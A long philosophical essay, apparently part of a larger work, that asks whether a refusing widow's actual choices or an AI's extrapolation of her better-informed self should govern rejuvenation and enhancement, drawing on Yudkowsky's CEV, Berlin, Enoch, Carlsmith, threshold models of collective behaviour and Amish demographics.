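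Suppose that Joan would accept the treatment only after ten years of reading, arguing with her priest and getting to know rejuvenated widows, and would then find her earlier refusal absurd. Her volition would be at a medium distance. Under the 2004 rules, the AI could keep the treatment available and stop anybody from closing off her chance to take it, but it would need much more confidence, and more agreement from other people, before it treated her. The rules would more readily let the AI stop her from doing something, so they would sometimes protect her old life even when she wished to give it up. For example, if she asked for an upload on the anniversary of her husband's death and would predictably be horrified by it later, the AI could make her wait.

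If Joan's preferences were extrapolated far enough, her extrapolated self might want her to merge with several thousand other minds in a way that no living person could understand. The AI shouldn't do that to her. If that self instead cared a great deal about funeral teas for some equally obscure reason, the AI should stop anyone from abolishing them, but it shouldn't make the town hold more.

The asymmetry gives Joan strong protection against implants and uploading, which would change her a great deal. It is less clear that it protects her wish to age and die. Her distant self's view might count as a "no" to her death rather than a "yes" to the treatment, and Yudkowsky wants an AI to listen carefully for "no". He also thinks it should take little agreement to prevent something that occupies only a small part of the possible futures, as her death at 85 would. But in practice the AI could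 prevent her death only by treating her after she has refused, and he counts "transformations undertaken" as a form of influence on the world. It seems more natural to see forced rejuvenation as a "yes" that needs strong support. The 2004 paper doesn't settle this, though, and someone who regards ageing as a disease could read the same rule as allowing the treatment.

### Why the protection might not last

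Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules while writing. He had been treating CEV both as a place where people might live, which he called a "Nice Place to Live", and as a starting procedure that would determine what humanity wanted and then replace itself with whatever humanity chose. He decided that the rules about agreement and influence mostly belonged to the Nice Place to Live. In the starting procedure, they might make it too hard for people to agree to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. The starting procedure could still include the rules as long as they didn't obstruct that replacement.

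This is a sensible precaution against locking in the programmers' mistakes, but it weakens the position of people who refuse change. The AI might no longer start with a bias against changing them, and they would have that protection only if humanity's extrapolated preferences favoured it.

He took the same approach to another rule that would help Joan. He thought that, to make the world a good place to live, CEV should choose a few background rules and not optimise every detail of people's lives. These rules would be something like laws of nature, which people could understand and plan around. An AI that followed this advice wouldn't redesign the parish rota. But one of his examples of a present background rule is that people age, weaken and die, which he called the opposite of what he would prefer. A new rule might be that nobody ages, or that nobody ages unless she chooses to. Both are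 easy to understand, but only the second would let Joan go on ageing, because the first would apply to everyone without any treatment she could refuse.

Yudkowsky also admitted that the result might be terrible by present standards. He thought that something about the future would certainly horrify us even if it went well, much as interracial marriage would have horrified Americans of 1800. He listed the possibility that everyone would be "uploaded whether they like it or not", though he neither predicted nor recommended it. He argued that present horror is poor evidence that a change is bad, and also that nobody should decide lightly to trust the procedure. He suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the outcome and be able to stop it.

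One questioner objected that the procedure could coerce people. Yudkowsky agreed that it could, partly because he had chosen a collective procedure over one that gave each person her own way. He still refused to write in a bill of rights, because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated preferences would add a bill of rights. It might well include Joan's right to refuse, but the procedure would not guarantee that.

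His own advice to humanity was to take things slowly after such an AI arrived, and he joked that this made him a "neanderthal conservative". He hoped CEV would give civilisation emergency first aid and some time to grow up, without doing its work for it. Joan might find this reassuring, but the procedure isn't supposed to give its designer's preferences any more weight than hers.

A later restatement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, offers small groups some further hope. If people's extrapolated wishes agree on not being killed but differ on pizza toppings, a friendly AI should prevent the killing and leave the toppings alone. It might leave lifespans alone for the same reason. A minority's strong preference can also outweigh a majority's weak one. The page's example is animals, which a few people might care about passionately while most people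 gained little by hurting them. In Joan's town, 9,800 people would gain little from transforming the other 200, so a strong refusal by the 200 should prevail if it survives extrapolation.

But strength of feeling can't be all that counts. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to one way of bargaining between extrapolated preferences, in which everyone starts with an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people truly want to make everyone else suffer, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. A 1 per cent chance of hell is then as bad as losing a guaranteed heaven, so this small group could use the threat to demand nearly everything. A rule that protects harmless minorities like Joan's parish must not give cruel minorities the same power.

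### Can one adviser appreciate such different lives?

So far I have assumed that there is a fact about what a fully informed Joan would want.

 Connie Rosati and David Sobel, two American philosophers, have given the best-known reasons to doubt it.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices such as the one between a secular and a religious life. Each option would make someone a different person, with different loves and hates. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts this with choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, which the same person can try without changing her tastes. Joan has to compare growing old in her parish with living for centuries with a much more powerful mind. An adviser could fully appreciate the parish only by feeling the comfort of a funeral tea as someone who expects her own funeral before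 long, and she might have to lose that feeling to appreciate the enhanced life. Rosati thinks an adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own from which to prefer either.

Rosati also argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. An adviser may need feelings that the actual person lacks, and she may then not care what the adviser wants. Norlin compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants it. If Joan+ has to acquire a passion for mathematics to judge the enhanced life, Joan can fairly ask what that passion has to do with her. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals about who to be are part of her motivation, so a full-information theory can take them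 into account. This reply helps if Joan has always wished she were cleverer, but not if she has never cared about being clever.

Norlin isn't convinced that Rosati has shown such an adviser to be impossible, only that one is very hard to imagine. He also points out that her arguments apply to advisers who know everything about a person's options, and may not apply to an adviser who knows only what the person herself could know. This more modest theory works quite well for rejuvenation, since Joan could learn a lot about it by spending time with rejuvenated widows. It helps much less with radical enhancement, because she may not yet be able to understand what makes that life good.

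Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. As Muehlhauser and crazy88 explain it, his argument starts from the claims that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. An adviser who had already lived for 500 years couldn't experience Joan's old age as Joan would, because the adviser would remember those centuries.

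Sobel thinks the best solution would be amnesia. The adviser would live one life, forget it, live the next, and get all her memories back at the end. But he finds problems with this too. Remembering the parish after centuries of other lives may be very different from having lived there, so she might still misjudge it. The process might also drive her mad. We could insist on a sane adviser, but perhaps anyone similar enough to Joan to speak for her would go mad.

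Even without amnesia, an informed Joan might give different advice at different times, and picking one date seems arbitrary. Sobel's last worry is that an adviser used to near-perfection might think the actual Joan better off dead, much as someone might think of her own life after severe brain damage. That would be an equally poor reason to let Joan die or to transform her. A reader of the Arbital page suggested giving the adviser only the knowledge and skills the actual person could acquire with enough time and resources. Such an adviser would be more likely to think Joan misinformed than hopeless.

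Muehlhauser and crazy88 think CEV can survive most of this because it has a different purpose. Railton needs a definition of Joan's good that gives the right answer in every case, while an AI only needs a reasonably accurate way to find out what she values. They suggest a parliament, an idea from Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of Joan, developed from different starting times and along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade with each other. Suppose 60 of 100 want rejuvenation, 40 want to grow old with their friends, and none wants an implant. They might agree to rule out the implant and keep the offer of rejuvenation open until the last friend has died.

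This would avoid the need for a single adviser who had lived every life, but the parliament's members might still misjudge lives that none of them had lived. Muehlhauser and crazy88 concede that a parliament may not resolve the worry about being better off dead. They also note that somebody has to choose the members, and that if most paths would drive Joan mad, a random selection would put the mad in charge. The parliament seems to be a good enough basis for rejecting the implant, which none of its members wants. It is much less persuasive for settling a 60–40 split over rejuvenation, since choosing different members could reverse the result.

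### The order of reflection

The members may disagree even if they all know the same facts. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to solve an abstract puzzle. The hunter might have been the scientist with a different upbringing, and the essay concludes that there is no set of values a person "really" wants. One commenter replied, much as Railton would, that the extrapolated self advises the present one and doesn't simply report its own wishes. A person can recommend a film she doesn't want to see again. This is a good reply, but it leaves open which of the many possible extrapolated selves should give the advice.

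Suppose Joan is going to spend a year among rejuvenated widows, nurse her friend Ruth through a final illness, and read what philosophers have written about immortality. If she nurses Ruth first, she may come to think that a good death completes a life and that the widows are missing something. If she meets the widows first, Ruth's death may seem a pointless waste. Joan would end up with the same information either way, and she need not have reasoned badly in either case. The number of possible orders grows quickly, from six for three experiences to 3,628,800 for ten.

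Yudkowsky recognized that an AI can't begin by asking what Joan would count as wisdom if she were wiser, because it would already need to know what wisdom was. It has to start with the present Joan and ask what she would count as wisdom if she knew more and thought faster. It then asks the resulting Joan again, keeping track of how far she has moved from the present one. Yudkowsky would let an AI try two orders of evaluation to find an answer on which humanity agreed. If neither worked, he thought the AI should give up rather than force an answer.

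Dependence on order is a serious problem for Railton's theory. If some versions of Joan+ would want Joan to accept and others would want her to refuse, there may be no fact about which is better for her. A defender could say the two lives are not comparable, which is plausible for a choice this large, but then full information doesn't determine what Joan should do.

The problem is less serious for CEV, because Yudkowsky expected some such disagreement and counted it as spread. Where the extrapolation diverges, he wanted the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. If half the possible orders of reflection lead Joan to accept and half lead her to refuse, the AI should keep the offer open and leave her alone. But the amount of spread depends on which orders the AI considers. If it left out every version of Joan who sat with Ruth before she met the widows, her refusal could look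 like a simple mistake, like being wrong about which box held the diamond.

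## When people refuse what their better-informed selves would choose, which counts?

Suppose the AI models Joan reflecting in 100 different orders, including several in which she nurses Ruth before she meets the widows. In 95 of them, the informed Joan wants the actual Joan to take the rejuvenation treatment. The AI tells Joan this and explains why. She thinks about it for a month and says no. We can no longer blame the disagreement on careless modeling, so we have to ask whether Joan's refusal counts or what the informed Joan wants for her.

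### Isaiah Berlin and the "real self"

The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the classic warning against siding with the better-informed self in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He distinguished negative liberty, which is freedom from interference by others, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. Self-mastery suggests two selves, one that rules and one that obeys. Philosophers had often identified the ruling self with reason, or with what a person would want at her best, and called it her real self. Berlin thought this let rulers ignore what people wanted and bully them in the name of what they "really" wanted.

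Berlin accepted that it is sometimes justified to coerce people for a goal they would pursue if they were more enlightened. But he rejected the further claim that they aren't being coerced because their real selves have chosen the goal. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what someone would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses.

An accurate extrapolation would remove some of the danger. A ruler who invents people's real selves tends to make them want whatever he wants, but a model built honestly from Joan's letters and habits might show that she would want more funeral teas and a new hospital ward. Berlin also complained that believers in a rational self expected all rational selves to agree, but theories like Railton's don't assume this.

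But impersonation is still wrong when the impersonator is right about what the person would choose. Suppose the model predicts that 140 of the town's 200 refusers would accept treatment if they were better informed, and it is wrong about only seven of them. If the health officer treats all 140 by force, he still coerces the 133 it was right about. He might be able to justify the coercion by the years of life they gain, but not by saying that 133 of them agreed, because all 140 refused.

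Joan also needs to be able to check that the model is accurate. This is easy if she only has a fact wrong. But if she can't understand the informed Joan's reasons, she can't tell an accurate model from a fabricated one. Berlin's worry about rulers who invent "real" selves for people therefore applies most strongly to the extrapolations that differ most from the actual person, even if some of them are right.

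### Why should an informed self's wishes matter?

David Enoch raised a more basic problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005). Some philosophers hold that what is good for a person depends on what she wants, but they count only what she would want if she were better informed. Enoch asks what justifies that restriction.

His test, which Enoch (2017) summarises in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, is whether moving from actual to ideal responses fits the reason for caring about responses in the first place. A thirsty person looks for water because it will quench her thirst, so water that would have been there under other conditions doesn't help her. A theory on which being red means looking red may be entitled to add "to normal observers in good light", depending on why anyone wanted to tie colour to how things look.

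If we care about Joan's wants because they are good evidence of what is good for her, it makes sense to correct them, since better-informed people are better judges. But this reason implies that something other than her wants makes her life go well. If we instead care about her wants because they are hers, it is unclear why anyone should replace them with those of a hypothetical woman who knows all of medicine. Enoch thinks theories on which our responses make things valuable fail his test once they idealise those responses.

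David Sobel replied that people who base a person's good on her desires can have their own reason to prefer informed desires. Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have missed that idealisation can play very different roles in such a theory. Sobel seems right about simple mistakes, since correcting them serves the wants a person already has. His reply is much less convincing when the extra information would change what that person cares about.

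### When hypothetical consent counts

Even if informed wishes don't determine what is good for Joan, they might make it permissible to treat her. Doctors give blood to unconscious patients partly because the patients would have agreed. This is called hypothetical consent, and it faces two common objections. One is that consent is a power, which has no effect until someone uses it, just as a runner doesn't get a medal for a race she would have won. The other is that hypothetical consent seems unnecessary. If a patient would have agreed because she wants to live, her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion on its own.

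Enoch answers the objection that hypothetical consent is idle with an analogy from chemistry. Suppose a substance affects an organism because it dissolves in water. Several physical structures could make it soluble, and any of them would have had the same effect, so its solubility explains the effect better than its particular structure does. Similarly, the patient might have agreed out of fear of death, duty to her children, or a desire to finish a philosophy paper. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would have agreed, so the doctor doesn't need to know which reason she would have had.

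This defence is strongest when the imagined conditions are modest, such as being conscious or well informed. Enoch thinks it is weaker when we ask what someone would accept if she were rational, because that may already be a question about how good the reasons are. So if an AI greatly improves Joan's character before asking what she wants, the AI's own standards may mostly determine the answer.

His answer to the objection about unused powers depends on why actual consent matters. He imagines patients who need a transfusion to survive. Some are Christian Scientists who refuse it for religious reasons, and others would refuse only because they are terrified of needles. He thinks doctors may treat an unconscious needle-phobic patient who would have refused. He is unsure about several other cases, but he is confident that treating the Christian Scientist is morally worse, whether or not she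 is conscious.

For Enoch, the two refusals differ in how deep they go. The phobic patient would probably like to be rid of his fear, but the Christian Scientist identifies with her faith and wants it to guide her, so treating her is a kind of assault on her self. Asking what the patients would want if they were rational doesn't help distinguish the cases, because we can suppose that rationality would rid him of his phobia and her of her religion. Asking how they would feel afterwards doesn't help either, since the Christian Scientist might be happy to be alive. This matters for Joan's town because the health officer may want to rely on the same kinds of prediction, such as that Joan would drop her objection if she were more rational and would thank him later.

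A person's decision can count even when none of her deep commitments is at stake. Enoch gives the example of his daughter, who sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. If he insists, the decision is his. He therefore separates two concerns about autonomy. Non-alienation is about whether a person's life fits her deepest commitments, and sovereignty is about who has the final say. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for non-alienation but not for sovereignty, because once he has decided to have the salt, what he would have decided in other circumstances is irrelevant. Enoch thinks sovereignty is especially important in politics. A dictatorship would deny people the final say even if its policies matched everyone's deep commitments.

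So the 95 informed Joans can't consent for the actual Joan while she is awake and refusing. Enoch doesn't claim that sovereignty always outweighs a life. A hard paternalist can still argue that centuries of life justify overriding her, but he has to be honest, as Berlin wanted, that he is overriding her.

The AI may also have asked its 100 Joans the wrong question. Enoch, discussing sex, suggests also asking an ideal adviser whether she would want something to happen to a person who had actually refused it. He thinks she would say no in the case of sex, but doubts that she would say no to every intrusion on the body. Of the 95 Joans who recommend the treatment, perhaps only five would want anyone to force it on her. Many people feel this way about smaller things. Enoch mentions another philosopher's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book, but would resent your borrowing it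 without asking.

A refusal can still be suspect. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) starts from the thought that consent is both extremely important and often suspect, then discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to the options they have. Joan grew up when nearly everyone died before 100, and she may have learnt to want the only kind of life available. That is a good reason to ask whether she would still choose it now, but a weaker reason to disbelieve her answer, because the alternative has been available to her for some time.

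Other writers would respect even a badly mistaken decision. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false beliefs make a person's decisions less autonomous. Ordinary opinion seems fairly close to this. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, an Oxford talk, reports studies in which people accepted consent as valid if the patient was capable of deciding autonomously, even if she didn't decide rationally or authentically. People might judge refusals differently from consent, and popular opinion can't settle the moral question. But setting aside Joan's refusal because it is irrational would probably have little public support.

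### Galaxy Joe

So far, the informed Joan has been someone the actual Joan could recognise. *Stratified Utopia* quotes a stranger case from the American philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who imagines a version of himself with full information and a vastly enhanced mind, called galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith his ideal world, in which intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines. He says it is "kind of like happiness", though probably not conscious, and that he can't explain its appeal any better to someone as limited as Carlsmith. He warns Carlsmith that choosing to create a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

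Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced him. But this proves little, because he would also agree with whatever a sufficiently clever brainwasher turned him into. Someone has to decide which processes improve a person's values and which merely replace them, and Carlsmith finds a problem with each way of deciding. If an outsider decides that people should reflect calmly, or with extra empathy, that choice depends on the outsider's own values. If Carlsmith's present preferences decide, he may be torn between several processes, and he can't be wrong about which to use. If his idealised self decides, the reasoning is circular, because he needs a process to find out who that self is. Choosing a process that approves of itself doesn't solve the problem, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

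The difficulty arises for human minds as well as galaxy-sized ones. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether being fully informed includes reading it. Joan could ask the same about the year among the rejuvenated widows. She might come to see what is good about their lives, or just get used to them.

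Carlsmith treats a person's possible idealised selves as advisers, whom the person can choose to trust to different degrees. He would be more inclined to listen to one who had seen far more of the world but was not much cleverer than he is. A person can still be mistaken on this view. If nearly all of someone's plausible idealised selves reject a choice, that is good reason to think the choice is a mistake, even if they disagree about much else. Joan should therefore take the figure of 95 out of 100 seriously, especially if those advisers can give her reasons she understands.

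Carlsmith also argues for respecting people's actual preferences whether or not they are right about their own good. He thinks a decent person gives some weight to what others want simply because they want it. In his example, a kind and law-abiding group of people spend all their spare money on paperclips. Their neighbours may think this is a sad waste, but trying to stop them would be meddling, because the group is using what is properly its own. Carlsmith doesn't extend this tolerance to sadists, or to people who abuse their children in private. Joan's refusal to have her own body altered is much more like collecting paperclips. Her neighbours would be meddling with the actual Joan, since the informed Joan exists only as a calculation.

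### Would most people follow their wiser selves?

Some people who think about advanced AI expect this conflict to fade because, given time and good advice, people would choose to be guided by their wiser selves. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks his friends who believe this are generalising from themselves, because they value seeking the truth above almost everything else. In his view, most people, if they had to choose, would keep a belief at the core of their identity rather than the principle of believing what they would believe if they were smarter and better informed. If a superintelligent AI told devout Christians that their faith was unfounded, he expects they would give up the AI, perhaps for a rival that agreed with them.

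This is a judgement about psychology, not a research finding. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom *Stratified Utopia* also quotes, similarly suspects that most people would find the idea of reflecting on the good senseless, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or see their reflective selves as undesirably alien. People who expect no change might happily accept extrapolation until they heard the result.

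Shlegeris can point to how churches work to protect belief, with their own youth groups, schooling and novels, and with advice to avoid situations that might lead a person astray. This is decent evidence that many people don't want to test their beliefs against everything they could encounter, but weaker evidence that they reject the guidance of a wiser self. A woman who is sure that her religion is true will expect her wiser self to believe it too. If an AI reports otherwise, she will conclude, perhaps correctly, that it was built badly.

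Researchers could tell distrust of the model apart from rejection of the principle by asking people to assume the model is accurate, and questioning them both before and after they hear its answer. If Joan agreed on Monday to follow her informed self and withdrew her agreement on Tuesday because she disliked the answer, that would support Shlegeris's claim. The longevity polls didn't include questions like these. For now, his claim seems plausible for beliefs that people build their lives around, but nobody knows whether it is true of most people or only a large minority.

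If he is even partly right, many people will ask not to be extrapolated at all. Joan might object to the modelling itself, because an AI that simulates her thoughts could discover things she has never told anyone. This is an ordinary and strong claim to privacy. Or she might object only to people acting on the result. Her extrapolated preference was supposed to have authority because it develops what she cares about, and one thing she cares about is not being governed in this way, so it would be odd to use that preference to override her objection.

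An enthusiast who replies that the informed Joan would withdraw her objection is using the procedure to authorise itself, which is Carlsmith's circle again. He would do better to find out whether she has misunderstood something. If she thinks the modelling requires a dangerous brain scan, someone should tell her it doesn't. If she still objects, her wish should stand, although doctors will then have a problem if she loses consciousness without having said what she wants.

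### Four rules and three refusals

Three members of the parish refuse the treatment. Peter refuses because he thinks it means six months in hospital, when it actually takes an afternoon. Agnes believes God forbids it. Joan likes an ordinary life and wants to grow old with her friends. The model predicts that all three would accept if they were better informed, in Agnes's case because she would lose her faith. There are at least four possible rules for deciding whether their refusals or their predicted choices should count.

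| Rule | Peter's factual mistake | Agnes's religious refusal | Joan's taste for ordinary life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual refusal always wins | He dies untreated unless he happens to learn the truth | She is left alone | She is left alone |
| Extrapolation always wins | He gets the treatment | She gets it against her faith | She gets it against her will |
| Extrapolation may inform but not override | He hears the facts and accepts | She hears what she is willing to hear, and decides | She hears the prediction, and decides |
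| Extrapolation only as far as the person endorses | He accepts, because he wants his factual errors corrected | Her refusal stands if she wants only reflection within her faith to count | It depends on how much change in her tastes she would allow |

If a person's actual refusal always counts, nobody needs a model of Joan's better-informed self, and no official can invent a real self for her. These are considerable advantages. But taken strictly, the rule also ends the matter when Peter says no, and he could die because of a misunderstanding that one sentence would have cleared up. Respecting his decision can't require letting that happen. A friend would explain the mistake to him even if Taylor is right that the decision is fully autonomous.

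If the extrapolated choice always counts, Peter gets what he would have wanted, but Agnes and Joan lose all control. So do people who want to be transformed. If Joan's nephew asked for an implant and 95 of his 100 informed selves opposed it, he couldn't have it. Officials would not need to ask anyone what they want. The rule's advantage is that it saves people who hear all the facts, refuse, and are wrong. They could lose centuries of life, and every other rule here may let some of them die.

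Using extrapolation to inform people without overriding them works best for anyone who can still answer. It solves Peter's problem almost at once. For Agnes it requires some tact, because telling a religious woman that a computer expects her to lose her faith could be cruel, or a way of wearing her down. She should hear what the treatment involves, but be free to decline to hear the prediction. Joan may want to hear why most of her informed selves would accept, and the offer can stay open while she thinks.

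This rule doesn't help when nobody can ask Peter or Agnes. Suppose each has a stroke, and only immediate rejuvenation can save them. Then relying on the extrapolation that each person endorses has a clear advantage. Doctors should treat Peter, since his refusal rested on an error he would want them to correct. They should probably let Agnes die, because her refusal is like the Christian Scientist's, and she never agreed to be judged by a version of herself without her faith. The case is harder if she would have panicked and begged for the treatment had she been awake. Enoch considers a similarly weak-willed Christian Scientist and thinks doctors should give him the transfusion if he is conscious and asks for it, but isn't sure what they should do if he is unconscious.

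The doctors would need to know how deep Joan's taste for ordinary life goes. If growing old with her friends is central to the life she wants, her refusal deserves much the same protection as Agnes's. If her taste is mostly habit, and she has often wished she were more adventurous, her refusal is closer to the one based on fear of needles. The doctors are unlikely to work this out in an emergency, so it would be better to ask her beforehand which changes she would want them to consider. She might want them to correct her mistakes about the treatment but ignore anything she would want only after her tastes had changed.

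The rule has the weakness Carlsmith identified, because it treats a person's present view of reflection as beyond criticism. Someone who has learnt to distrust all reflection will endorse none of it, so her actual refusal always wins. The rule could also bind people too tightly. Suppose Joan signs a statement asking for whatever she would want after five years among the widows, and later refuses the treatment while fully awake. Sovereignty favours her present refusal over the earlier statement. It is probably best to use extrapolation only to inform people who can answer for themselves, and to follow the extrapolation they have endorsed when they can't.

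### Offering more life at death

*Stratified Utopia* includes a proposal to apply this kind of extrapolation on a huge scale. People in its more ordinary worlds would live and die much as they do now. Firewalls would keep them from learning about the stranger worlds elsewhere, so that ordinary concerns didn't come to seem trivial. The essay acknowledges that this looks unjust, since most of those people would have worse lives than they could have had. So at death they could move to one of the other worlds, in a body or as an upload, if they would endorse this on reflection. Anyone who believes that death should be final would stay dead.

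The proposal is appealing because Joan could have her whole ordinary life, funeral included, and then more life if she would want it. But her beliefs could conflict with what she would endorse on reflection. If Agnes thinks death should be final and a better-informed Agnes would disagree, the essay seems to side with the actual Agnes, which makes its rule closer to endorsed extrapolation than to extrapolation without limits.

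The larger problem is that nobody asks these people. An unconscious patient can't answer, through no fault of the doctor, but the people behind the firewall could have answered if the scheme's designers had told them there was a choice. Relying on hypothetical consent is much harder to justify when those who rely on it have made actual consent impossible.

The designers could instead wake each person after death and ask. Suppose 1,000 people die, and 600 would want more life while 400 would not. A model that is right about 90 per cent of each group would revive 540 people who want it and 40 who don't, and would leave dead 60 who would have chosen to live. Waking everyone would save all 600 but disturb 400 who wanted death to be the end. For most of those 400, the harm would be brief, because they could say no and die. For Agnes it might be a serious wrong, so the designers ought to leave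 alone anyone who had already said death should be final.

The essay also suggests copying people during their lives, with one copy staying behind and another moving on. The Joan who stayed would keep her life, but she might object to being copied as strongly as she objected to the treatment, and she wouldn't know it had happened.

The firewall would also affect the ordinary life it was meant to protect. If Joan's husband had moved on at his death, she might tend his grave for twenty years without knowing that he was alive. She wants her old life to be real, and a widowhood based on a deception is not obviously real. The designers could instead tell people that more life may be available, without describing the other worlds, and let them record an answer they can change at any time. This knowledge would change what funerals mean, but the designers could then rely on what Joan had actually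 said.

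## Can a life stay the same when everyone else's changes?

Suppose the town respects Joan's answer completely. Nobody treats her, copies her or nags her, and the offer stays open. Her life may still change almost as much as if she had accepted. The hardware shop closes because few people repair their own houses any more. The bank stops employing clerks, and the chemist stops stocking her blood pressure tablets. A friend from the choir has the treatment, takes up mountain climbing and visits less often. By the time Joan is 80, her age earns her no particular respect, since many of her neighbours are over 100 and still physically strong.

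The people she shared her old life with have stopped living it, though nobody has broken a promise to her. How many of them stop can depend on even small differences between towns.

### A town of 100 people

The best-known model of this process is in the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he thought the model also applied to migration, going to college and taking up new inventions.

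In a hypothetical town of 100 residents, each can keep the old life or leave it for a transformed one. Each resident has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, which is the number of others who must leave before that resident will. The resident with a threshold of 0 leaves first, because he would like the new life whatever anyone else did. His departure is enough for the resident with a threshold of 1 to leave, and those two departures are enough for the resident with a threshold of 2. This continues until the town is empty, even though the last resident to leave would have stayed if one neighbour had stayed too.

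Now replace the resident whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first resident still leaves, but everyone else needs to see at least two people leave before following, so the other 99 keep the old life.

Granovetter's general rule is

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

where r(t) is the share of people who have left by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. Departures stop when r = F(r). In the first town, whenever n people have left, n + 1 people have thresholds of n or lower, so there is always one more to go. In the second, one person has left and only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

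The two towns could have the same laws, including the same right to refuse, and their residents are almost the same, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51. Yet the first community disappears and the second loses a single member. Half the people in the first town would have stayed if 50 of their neighbours had, so a visitor who concluded that they never cared much about their old life would be making the kind of inference Granovetter warned against.

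Granovetter found the same sensitivity in groups whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures how much the thresholds vary, is 12, about four people in 100 leave. If it is 13, practically everyone does, because the wider curve contains a few more people willing to go early.

Real people are less predictable than this, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to such small differences. In the second town, somebody will eventually leave for an unrelated reason, perhaps to live near a son. That will bring the departures to two, so both residents with a threshold of 2 will follow, and the town will empty after all.

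The simple model also treats every departure as equal, but Joan would mind losing her daughter far more than losing a stranger. People also act on guesses about each other, and the 2013 Pew poll suggests these guesses can be badly wrong. A resident with a threshold of 40 who wrongly expects 60 people to leave may go before anyone else has.

### Paying for everybody to quit

Granovetter's model predicts what people do, but not whether they are glad about the result. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that measured this for TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students.

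The researchers first asked users how much they would have to be paid to give up a platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed on it. The students had no reason to exaggerate, because the researchers would later draw a random amount and offer it to some of them, but only to those whose earlier answers implied that they would accept. On average, users wanted $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. The figures fell to $39 and $37 when users imagined that the researchers were also asking the other participants at their university to quit.

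The last choice was whether to switch off the platform for every participant at the university, including the student herself. She could demand money for this or pay to make it happen. The average user was willing to pay $24 to be rid of TikTok and $6 for Instagram, and non-users would pay more. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, or a collective trap, in which people use something they wish did not exist.

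TikTok shows how a trap works if we count a campus without it as zero. The average user values being on TikTok along with everyone else at −$24. She would also need $55 to leave alone, so being the only one without it must be worth −$24 − $55 = −$79 to her. Joining recovers $55 of the loss that other people's use imposes on her, so she keeps scrolling even though she would pay to have TikTok gone from the whole campus. When asked why they stayed, such users most often cited fear of missing out.

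The figures are fairly rough. An earlier version of the study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), reports that only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and some of those who declined didn't want to be offline while their friends were not. The researchers promised to shut the platform down across a campus only if they recruited two-thirds of its students, and Instagram respondents put the chance of this at about 45 per cent. The estimated size of the trap also depends on which question users are asked. About 60 per cent of TikTok users would pay something to switch it off for everyone, but only 33 per cent said outright that they would prefer a world without it.

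Still, the experiment is good evidence that people can rush to adopt something without being glad that it exists. If 9,800 of the 10,000 adults in Joan's town accept an implant, we can't infer that they all wanted to live in a town where nearly everyone has one.

The study doesn't show that enhancement would be a trap. The researchers asked the same questions about map apps, which people still valued even when everyone would lose them, and only 5 per cent preferred a world without them. A map app is useful even to someone whose friends don't have one, and so is a healthy heart. Rejuvenation therefore looks more like a map app, while an implant that mainly helped people follow each other's conversation would look more like Instagram. The students were also deciding whether to give up an app for only four weeks, after which they could reinstall it. Even if enhancement were a trap, the people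 who wanted to escape may not be entitled to end it for everyone else, especially when the others would lose decades of life.

### How the Amish have managed it

The Amish are the most encouraging example for anyone who wants to keep an old way of life inside a richer and faster society. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts the number in the United States and Canada who still travel by horse and buggy at 421,200, up 32 per cent since 2017. The population doubles about every 20 years. The college counted 43 new settlements in the past year and none that dissolved. On average, at least 85 per cent of Amish children join the church as young adults.

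Retention alone would not produce this growth. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff estimate in *Amish fertility in the United States* (2025) that Amish women have about six children each. If 85 per cent of six children stay, each couple supplies 5.1 adults to the next generation. A community with the same retention rate but two children per couple would supply only 1.7, and would shrink by nearly half in four generations. Joan's parish probably has families of ordinary size and draws few converts, so it might not survive even if most of its children stay.

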